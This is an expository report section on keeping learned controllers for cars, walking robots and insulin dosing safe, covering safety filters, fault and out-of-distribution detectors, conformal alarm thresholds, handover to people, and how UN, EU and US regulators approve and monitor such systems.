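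### Allowing for an uncertain model

Engineers can keep the braking car safe on wet roads by always assuming braking of 3 m/s². The car must then keep a gap of 66.7 metres to a stopped obstacle at 20 m/s, or slow to 15.5 m/s when the gap is 40 metres. If ice could reduce braking to 1 m/s², the gap at 20 m/s would have to be 200 metres. A car that always assumes poor grip would be needlessly slow on dry roads. It could drive normally there if it had a detector that reliably identified poor grip in time.

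How cautious a robust shield is depends on the data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use recorded transitions to calculate a range for each unknown probability, then assume the most dangerous values in those ranges. In their experiments, shields that used a single best estimate of each probability could violate the safety requirement.

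Their shield also keeps a budget for the risk of the whole run. By contrast, the probabilistic shields in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* can permit the same risky action at every step, because they ignore risk already taken. Suppose the total allowed risk is 10 percent and an action has a 6 percent chance of causing an accident. If the first attempt goes well, the remaining budget r must satisfy

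0.06 + 0.94r ≤ 0.10

so r is at most 4.3 percent, and the shield blocks a second attempt. If the data show only that the risk is between 4 and 8 percent, the shield uses 8 percent, and r falls to 2.2 percent. More data narrow the range and allow more freedom.

The guarantee holds with the same confidence as the ranges, as long as conditions match those in the recorded data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the model and the real system can make the direction of the filter's corrections inconsistent.

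### What the sensors miss

A filter can only protect against hazards that its description of the world includes. If the sensors can misjudge the gap by 2 metres and the speed by 1 metre per second, a filter for the dry road must allow for a speed of 21 metres per second and require a measured gap of at least 38.8 metres instead of 33.3. Each tenth of a second of delay adds about 2 metres. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to allow for delayed observations and tests them in a driving simulator.

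A safety margin does not help if the car fails to detect a van at all, because the filter will treat the road as clear even if its calculations are correct. Waymo's onboard validation layer has the same weakness if it uses the same faulty perception data as the Waymo Driver. A separate sensor for the filter can reduce the risk of shared errors, but heavy rain might impair both sensors at once.

### Dose limits and the missing safe set

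The simplest medical filter is a hard dose limit:

dose given = the smaller of the proposed dose and the limit

This guarantees that no single dose exceeds the limit, but permitted doses can still harm the patient. Suppose the limit is 4 units of insulin, and each unit lowers a patient's glucose by 1 mmol/L. The largest permitted dose brings the patient from 10 mmol/L down to 6. The same dose would bring a patient who is twice as sensitive from 10 down to 2, which is dangerously low. Two permitted doses an hour apart could do the same to the first patient, because injected insulin keeps working for several hours.

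A better filter would count the insulin still active in the body and adjust for each patient's sensitivity. But sensitivity changes with illness and exercise, and a missed meal can make a normally safe dose dangerous. Doctors cannot test a patient's response to an overdose the way engineers measure a car's braking on a test track. The patient model behind RL-DITR, the insulin system described earlier, was wrong by 2.1 mmol/L on average. A filter that allowed for errors of that size would reject many useful doses, and individual errors can be larger.

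A car can usually stop and wait safely, but stopping a patient's treatment can be as dangerous as continuing it. Without insulin, a patient with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. If a patient in septic shock stops receiving a vasopressor, their blood pressure can collapse within minutes. A fixed upper limit on the vasopressor dose prevents some overdoses but could also block the dose that a deteriorating patient needs.

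The limits can also conflict. More fluid may raise a sepsis patient's blood pressure but worsen fluid build-up in the lungs, and for some patients no dose may keep both within a safe range. A filter cannot keep a patient in a safe set if no such set exists or if the patient arrives outside it.

Partial protection is still worthwhile. An insulin pump can stop delivery when low glucose is predicted from sensor readings, although the insulin already under the skin keeps acting. Doctors can also reject a dose because of something missing from the records, such as the patient having stopped eating, but the doses they accept are not proven safe.

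## Can a controller recognise that conditions have changed and hand over in time?

A car whose safety filter is designed for a dry road can still be safe on ice if something detects the ice while there is room to slow down. In *out-of-distribution detection*, a program monitors the controller's inputs, or the results of its actions, and raises an alarm when they differ too much from the training data. In simulation, the best detectors recognise most sensor faults. They are weaker when the same action starts to have different effects. Even a prompt alarm is useful only if there is a safe way to hand over control.

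### Why confidence is a poor alarm

A network can be most confident about images unlike any in its training data. Suppose it reduces each camera image to a number x and calculates the probability that the lane is clear as 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). The training images gave values of x between −1 and 1, so the probability never exceeded 88 percent. If a flooded road that reflects the sky gives x = 5, the probability rises to 99.995 percent. The formula measures how far an image lies from the boundary between "clear" and "blocked", and an unfamiliar image can lie very far from it.

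Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that large robot policies tend to confidently carry out erratic actions in unfamiliar scenes.

### What the detectors measure

*Ensemble disagreement* compares the predictions of several networks trained on different samples of the same data. The predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce.

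Another detector measures *distance from the training data*. The usual measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how quantities vary together. Suppose faster cars usually keep longer gaps, with a correlation of 0.9 between speed and gap. A car whose speed and gap are both 1.5 standard deviations above average is at a distance of 1.5. If the gap is instead 1.5 standard deviations below average, the distance is 6.7, although neither value is unusual on its own.

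Both detectors would miss ice if the sensors can't distinguish it from a dry road. The networks would all predict the same wrong braking distance, and the speed and gap would look ordinary. *Prediction error*, the difference between what a learned model of the car predicts and what happens, can reveal the ice. If the model predicts braking at 6 m/s² but the road allows only 2 m/s², the car slows by 0.2 m/s in a tenth of a second instead of the predicted 0.6 m/s.

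A single error of 0.4 could be sensor noise, so *statistical tests over time* add up the evidence. One long-established test, CUSUM, updates a running total at each reading:

total = max(0, previous total + error − slack)

With a slack of 0.2 and an alarm threshold of 1, the icy road triggers the alarm after five readings, or half a second. But the errors appear only once the car brakes, and from 15 metres per second it needs 56 metres to stop on this ice. A controller that waits to brake until the van is 40 metres away gets its first evidence of ice 16 metres too late.

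### Fast alarms and missed faults

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors on six simulated control tasks, with ten separately trained policies per task. The faults were noisy readings, readings that dropped to zero, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator. The table shows five of the detectors:

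| Detector | Normal steps flagged when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Average steps to first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 34.5% | 27 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 38.5% | 53 |
| Prediction error (PEDM) | 22.0% | 13 |
| CUSUM | 50.5% | 183 |
| ACTI (the new method) | 12.8% | 11 |

ACTI predicts each step forwards and backwards, compares the result with what is normal at that point in a run, and averages over 20 steps. A version without the backward model performed about as well and raised the alarm two steps sooner, so the researchers recommend the simpler version.

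The delays in the last column come from a more cautious threshold, which flags about 5 percent of normal steps. A detector that flagged 5 percent of steps at random would first fire after 20 steps on average, so a delay of 11 steps is less impressive than it looks.

Detector scores can also drift during a normal run. When the researchers compared late steps with early ones in fault-free runs, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find a fault. They therefore compared each faulty run with a fault-free run at the same point. Detection rates published without this control may be too high.

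The main comparison left out changes in how the world responds to actions, partly because severe versions were numerically unstable in three of the six tasks. *OOD-RL-Bench*, an earlier test by the same team (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), included such changes in a simulated lunar lander. It scored detectors by the chance that they rate a faulty step as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detector for each fault scored 0.999 for sensor noise, but only 0.697 for delayed readings and 0.636 when the dynamics changed only while the main engine fired. Prediction error ranked best overall, but its first alarm came on average 272 steps after the fault, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score in normal validation data, which prevents most false alarms but delays real ones.

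### From a rate to alarms per hour

A low false-alarm rate per check can still mean frequent false alarms. A detector that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a rate of 0.1 percent gives about 36 false alarms an hour, and 5 percent gives 1,800. If a dangerous change occurs once in 100 hours and the detector always catches it, the 0.1 percent rate still produces about 3,600 false alarms for every real one.

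A shadow that triggers one false alarm often triggers the next, because images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. Requiring five alarms in a row before handing over therefore prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the checks were independent, in which case it would eliminate almost all of them. Waiting for the fifth alarm also delays the handover by 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 15 metres per second travels 6 metres.

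The fall predictor in *SafeFall*, which checks a humanoid robot 50 times a second, shows the trade-off between false alarms and warning time. The researchers varied how long before impact the training data labelled the robot as falling:

| Stable readings wrongly flagged | False flags per hour | Average warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 72 | 0.29 seconds |
| 0.06% | 108 | 0.41 seconds |
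| 0.16% | 288 | 0.70 seconds |

These rates come from runs with deliberate disturbances, so ordinary walking may cause fewer false flags. Several false flags may also come from the same stumble. But a single flag is enough to make the robot drop to the floor.

### A threshold from 19 runs

*Conformal prediction* sets an alarm threshold that keeps false alarms below a chosen rate, without assuming any particular distribution of scores. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the threshold for each task at the highest alarm score reached in any of 19 successful runs. Under the same conditions, a new successful run's highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 runs, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is 1 in 20.

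With n calibration runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up and counting from the lowest. The guarantee is

Pr(any false alarm during a new successful run) ≤ α

Ten calibration runs are too few for a 5 percent limit, because the lowest rate they can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9 percent. The limit also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate.

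The guarantee requires the scores to be *exchangeable*, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same when their order changes. Successive readings within a drive usually aren't exchangeable, which is one reason to use one score per run.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, so an alarm that never sounded would satisfy it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested an alarm on robots that had learned by imitation. The alarm sounded only when the camera images were unfamiliar and the proposed actions were also uncertain. The best version flagged 91 percent of failing runs, on average 30 percent of the way through the allotted time. It also flagged 35 percent of successful runs, and its threshold did not meet the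 conditions for the guarantee. With a threshold that did, the alarm flagged 72 percent of failing runs and 16 percent of successful ones. This false alarm rate is still above the permitted rates of 1 to 10 percent, probably because many test runs used changed objects or starting positions.

Unfamiliar scenes don't always lead to failure, so detectors that look for them can raise false alarms. In the 2026 study by Römer and colleagues, two detectors of unfamiliar images raised false alarms in 42 and 46 percent of successful runs. A detector based on disagreement between two copies of the policy did so in only 19 percent. However, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successful and failed runs) was 72 percent, which implies that it caught only about 63 percent of failures. On real robots, using four copies instead of two raised balanced accuracy from 73 to 78 percent, but increased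 the time the detector added to each decision from 89 to 251 milliseconds.

### When the policy changes its own data

A policy's actions determine which situations it reaches, so changing the policy breaks exchangeability. If fine-tuning teaches the car to brake later, its new runs contain shorter gaps than the 19 calibration runs, and a new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that this happens at every policy update. Its remedy is to widen the safety margin in proportion to the policy change, which requires assuming a limit on how strongly other road users react.

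*Weighted* conformal prediction instead gives the runs importance-sampling weights, which are just as unstable here when runs are long. Suppose the 19 old runs each have a weight of 1 and the new run has a weight of 5, which is 5/24 of the total. Even if the alarm threshold is set at the highest old score, the method can then only limit the false-alarm rate to 21 percent. It can guarantee a rate of at most 5 percent only by never raising the alarm.

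Weighting corrects for a new policy but assumes that the world still responds in the same way, so it does not cover changes such as ice on the road. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, add that developers lose the guarantee if they use the same data to pick the most aggressive policy that looks safe, because this favours policies that look safer in the data than they are. Their method limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action than a known safe policy does, and sets that limit in a way that preserves the guarantee. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proved that conformal guarantees can in theory cover any shift, but the general calculation takes far too much computation to be practical.

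Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts to errors as they occur. Suppose a program predicts a range for each braking distance, with a target error rate of 5 percent. After each miss it lowers its working error rate by 0.019, which widens the range, and after each success it raises the rate by 0.001. One miss therefore balances 19 successes, and the long-run share of misses approaches 5 percent even if the roads freeze. But the program needs the result of every prediction, and its first predictions on ice may all be wrong, when even one miss may cause a crash.

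### Slowing, stopping and falling

Slowing down is often the least disruptive response to an alarm. On the icy road, reducing speed from 15 to 10 metres per second cuts the stopping distance from 56 to 25 metres, even if nobody has identified the problem. If the alarm is false, slowing down only delays the car slightly.

Stopping can create a new hazard. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², needs 120 metres to stop. If a stationary car comes into view 100 metres ahead, the driver hits it at about 56 km/h. A stopped car can also block a city street. *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman stuck behind two Waymos at an intersection for 50 minutes before she called the police. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA identified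 a "pattern of driverless AVs" interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from manufacturers. Neither account shows that a detector caused the cars to stop, but detectors that stop cars more often would add to the problem.

A walking robot may have no safe way to stop. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a humanoid to come to a standstill and two networks to estimate whether it still can. If either estimate is unfavourable in any of the last five readings, the robot no longer tries to stop upright and its joints only dampen the fall. The stopping policy succeeded from 96.4 percent of 179,650 simulated starting states, taken from human movements it had not trained on. On the real robot, it failed in 28 of 30 attempts during the hardest motion. In a separate simulation with familiar movements, the check wrongly approved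 31 of the 797 stops that failed and wrongly rejected 1,491 of the 15,364 that would have succeeded. Each wrong rejection would make the robot fall unnecessarily.

The way a robot falls also affects which parts hit the ground. In *SafeFall*'s simulations, the head or hands hit the ground 56 percent of the time when the joints only dampened the fall, and 0.7 percent of the time when the robot used a trained protective fall.

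In a hospital, the usual fallback is to keep the current dose and call a doctor, but the illness continues in the meantime. If a patient's mean blood pressure is 70 mmHg and falls by 1 mmHg each minute, a doctor who arrives after ten minutes finds it at 60, below the usual target of 65. A controller that raises an alarm only at the end of a four-hour time step could do so far too late.

### Handing over to a person

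*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, defines takeover time as the interval between a car's takeover request and the driver's first conscious input. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, covering 129 studies, found an average of about 2.7 seconds. At 15 metres per second, a car covers about 40 metres in that time, which is the distance to the van in the earlier example, and the driver may still need to work out what is wrong. A falling robot with 0.4 seconds of warning can't wait for a person. Robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, so they need to reach a safe state before remote staff can help.

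People also stop paying attention to systems that usually work. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. The car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. When false alarms are frequent, drivers learn to dismiss them.

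Expertise reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

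The task was image reading, but doctors who review an RL policy's dosing recommendations face a similar temptation to agree. Doctors in the Chinese trial approved 752 of 760 insulin doses, which could mean that the advice was good or that they did not check it carefully. Researchers could tell the two apart by including deliberately wrong doses in simulated cases and counting how many the doctors reject.

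## What do regulators and standards require before and after deployment?

Alarms and human supervisors miss some failures, so someone has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable before a controller goes into use. In all three sectors, regulators ask the manufacturer to follow a documented safety process and argue that the risk is reasonable. They seldom set a maximum failure rate for learned controllers. Most allow new versions after another check or under a plan agreed in advance, and they rely heavily on manufacturers to notice when performance declines.

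### Voluntary standards

Standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US safety organisation UL are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Many companies follow them anyway, partly because doing so helps show that they took reasonable care.

| Standard | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | 2020, third edition 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous products |
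| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Road hazards that arise without a component fault |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI in road vehicles |
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | 2025 | Industrial robots and their workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1 | Drafting began in 2025 | Industrial robots that must actively keep their balance |
| ISO 14971 | 2019 | Risk management for medical devices |

ISO 26262, an older car standard, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as a car misreading traffic cones and driving into a closed lane. Under ISO 21448, developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones in simulation and on the road. They set their own target for the remaining risk and must justify it.

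ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to training data, model testing and monitoring in use. Approval authorities have little other guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has pointed out that several UN vehicle regulations, including those on braking and steering, require a functional safety assessment, but the UN has no framework for assessing AI in a safety-critical system.

### The UN rules for automated cars

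On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first worldwide requirements for automated driving, in two versions under two treaties. One version, draft UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of members object within six months, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that opt out.

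Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States. It binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. Members are expected to start that process, but a country that cannot adopt the rules may explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). China plans national rules with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

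Under both versions, an automated car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. To show this, manufacturers need a safety management system covering the product's whole life, a safety case, and results from simulation, test tracks and real roads (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). UN News (2026) reports that auditors check the management system and that simulators must meet credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks.

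Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they apply the human benchmark, and no single approach is presumed better. Suppose a stopped van comes into view 35 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. A careful driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 30 metres. A driver who brakes equally hard but takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 41 metres and hits the van. A manufacturer that models the slower driver could count a collision with the van as unavoidable.

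The European Union has had binding approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The rules require manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk in relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime.

### Recalls and permits in the United States

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve driving software before release. Its main power comes after release, when it can investigate and order a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it and provide a remedy. Federal law has no general requirement for a safety case before a vehicle is sold. NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and work zones, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

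States can require permission before deployment. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the operational design domain, and the Public Utilities Commission oversees passenger service. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), the DMV approved a new vehicle and a larger area, including San Diego and Sacramento, in November 2025. Waymo then needed the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

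The approved domain covered freeways, all speed limits, and all rain and fog. It excluded driverless operation during "widespread snow or ice accumulation". That wording would still allow a car to encounter a single icy patch under a bridge. The DMV can also withdraw permission, as it did a year later when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

### May a car keep learning after approval?

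In June 2024, the UN forum adopted the 2023 draft guidance on software updates as GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). Guidance does not bind manufacturers, but UN approval practice is consistent with it. In a 2022 discussion summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the car industry's representative supported the working party's view that a new version of AI software relevant to approval needs its own approval.

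This approach suits a fleet that receives one fixed version at a time. If each car learned separately, two cars of the same model would soon have different policies, and a test of one would no longer cover the other. By 2021, UN experts had identified learning in individual vehicles as an unresolved regulatory issue, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Governments are still debating how much to check at each update. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, so that each model update would not need re-approval. This would make updates faster, but it would also make authorities more dependent on the company's own tests. At another meeting that month, Japan raised concerns that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause in cars that use one network for the entire driving task. In the United States, a company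 can generally release new driving software without federal approval, although a state permit may restrict where the cars use it.

Under the UN rules, manufacturers monitor their cars in use and report safety-related incidents to authorities. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission has tested possible warning signs on driving records that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But this indicator would rate a car alone in a closed lane as safe, because the car has plenty of distance ahead.

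The ITF recommends that governments require incident reports along with the total distance driven and the driving conditions. This information would have made it easier to judge whether Waymo's software updates worked.

### A safety case for a fine-tuned policy

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600 describes what a safety case should contain and calls for independent assessment, but sets no maximum accident rate. A company that has fine-tuned its driving policy might, for example, claim that the new version will enter a closed freeway lane at most once in 10,000 closures.

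The argument is that the car would enter a closure only if two safeguards failed together. The car avoids closures marked on its map. If a closure is missing from the map, the policy must recognise the cones. If each safeguard fails for at most 1 percent of closures and the failures are independent, both fail for at most 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000 closures.

As evidence, the company checks 300 road-work permits against its map and finds every closure marked. It also drives the car past 300 different closures with the map markings switched off and a safety driver on board, and the car enters none of them. By the rule of three, the map misses fewer than 1 percent of closures and the car enters fewer than 1 percent of unmarked ones, each at 95 percent confidence.

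An assessor should doubt this evidence for two reasons. First, the 300 drives used the policy from before fine-tuning. When the company replays them, the fine-tuned policy behaves identically at 290 of the 300 closures. Those 290 support a limit no lower than 1.03 percent, so the company has to drive the other ten again.

The second doubt concerns independence. Road-work permits do not cover emergency closures after a crash, when police may have time to put out only a few cones. Suppose that one closure in 200 is an emergency closure missing from the map, and that the policy steers the car into the closed lane in a fifth of these cases. The car would then enter one closed lane in 1,000, ten times the claimed rate, although both tests could easily have produced the same clean results. The company could test staged emergency closures, or keep its cars off any freeway with a reported crash and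 exclude those freeways from its claim.

The company can also check the claim after release. If the claim is true and the fleet passes 500 closures a day, it should enter a closed lane about 0.35 times a week. If the entries are also independent, the probability of three in one week is about half a percent. The company could agree in advance to suspend freeway service if three occurred in one week.

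### Robots that change their own behaviour

ISO 10218 has detailed requirements for stopping industrial robots, limiting their speed and protecting people from harmful contact. Engineers can enforce these limits regardless of which policy controls the robot. The limits are harder to apply to a walking robot, which may fall if its power is cut. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover that hazard, but ISO standards usually take about three years to develop.

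In the United States, employers must protect workers from recognised serious hazards, but industrial robots need no general federal approval before sale. European Union law is more specific. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the trade association AREA (2026).

The manufacturer must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. An independent body must assess systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A learned policy for sorting parts may not need that assessment if a conventional system enforces the speed and force limits. A humanoid robot's balance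 control might count as a safety function, because a fall could injure someone. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a policy that engineers trained by machine learning and then froze.

A robot may learn after sale, but the learning must not change its settings or rules in a way that creates a hazardous situation. No learner can guarantee this without knowing beforehand which changes are harmless, as the two-worlds argument showed. The practical solution is to keep the safety limits outside the part that learns. A factory can become subject to the manufacturer's legal duties if it fine-tunes a robot in a way the manufacturer did not plan and this creates a hazard that needs new protective measures.

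The EU's Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines to record data on safety-related decisions, which helps investigators after an accident. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the full set of high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These include wider duties to look for declining performance, through post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

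The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection as moved, not dropped. Still, once the Machinery Regulation starts to apply, its rules on self-evolving behaviour could be in force for about 18 months before the added AI duties are.

### Medical devices and planned changes

Under US law, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device, provided that the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A neural network that outputs a dose without a usable explanation would have difficulty meeting that condition. An insulin pump that delivers the doses itself is a device, and its manufacturer needs Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance or approval before selling it.

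The manufacturer generally has to show that the device is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA guidance on AI is not binding, but it describes what reviewers expect. A draft from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe how they developed and tested the model, how it performs in different patient groups, and how they will monitor it.

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan*, under which a manufacturer can make specified changes without a new application. The FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, divides the plan into three parts: the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The plan may include automatic updates. For a controller that sets insulin doses, a plan might allow monthly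 retraining on new records from the same type of patient, with a fixed maximum dose and a test that every version must pass.

Such a plan depends on its acceptance test to block harmful updates. If the test wrongly passes 5 percent of harmful updates and 12 are submitted in a year, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one passes, assuming independent errors. That assumption may fail if the test relies on old patient records, because the same hidden confounder could affect all 12 results. The plan therefore makes learning after approval lawful but does not solve the problem of evaluating a new policy.

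Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. A policy that slowly gets worse at controlling glucose might cause no death or serious injury for months. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has applied since May 2021. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs an independent assessment, and it falls into the highest risk class if a wrong decision could cause death. Manufacturers must monitor their devices and report serious incidents, as well as any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. Reports of such a rise could reveal some forms of drift. Changes that could affect safety may need further approval.

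The AI Act will add requirements on data, human oversight, robustness and monitoring. A system may keep learning without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them. Providers must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data for later learning.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028. They apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in a separate list of uses, such as employment and education. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that many of the technical standards and assessment procedures are still in development.

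A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Further units of the same model can also be sold without meeting the new requirements. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The exemption could encourage a company to leave an old dosing policy unchanged even when patients or treatment habits have changed, because a major retraining might subject the device to the full requirements.

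### Does a good process limit the risk?

Regulators have good reasons to examine processes as well as test results. Nobody can list every road closure or patient in advance, but a company with a sound process can respond to hazards the regulator did not foresee. A written safety case also exposes assumptions, such as the independence of two safeguards, that a high average score would hide. Other industries have relied on safety cases for decades. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the public inquiry recommended them for British offshore installations.

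But a safety process can be complete on paper while the risk remains unknown. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. A developer of learned controllers could make the same mistake by collecting evidence for a conclusion it had already reached.

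The UN rules are open to this objection because they follow what Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls a "safety assurance" approach instead of setting explicit performance metrics. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for finding new hazards without knowing how many the company has missed. Some checks may also be missing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026, Britain identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific provision for assessing them.

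A regulator can narrow this gap by requiring companies to state, for each important claim, a maximum failure rate, a confidence level and the conditions under which the claim holds. Companies would also have to name the result that would make them withdraw the claim. For rare failures, the evidence might support only a loose limit on the failure rate, but the regulator could then restrict the controller to certain roads, tasks or patients until the evidence improved.
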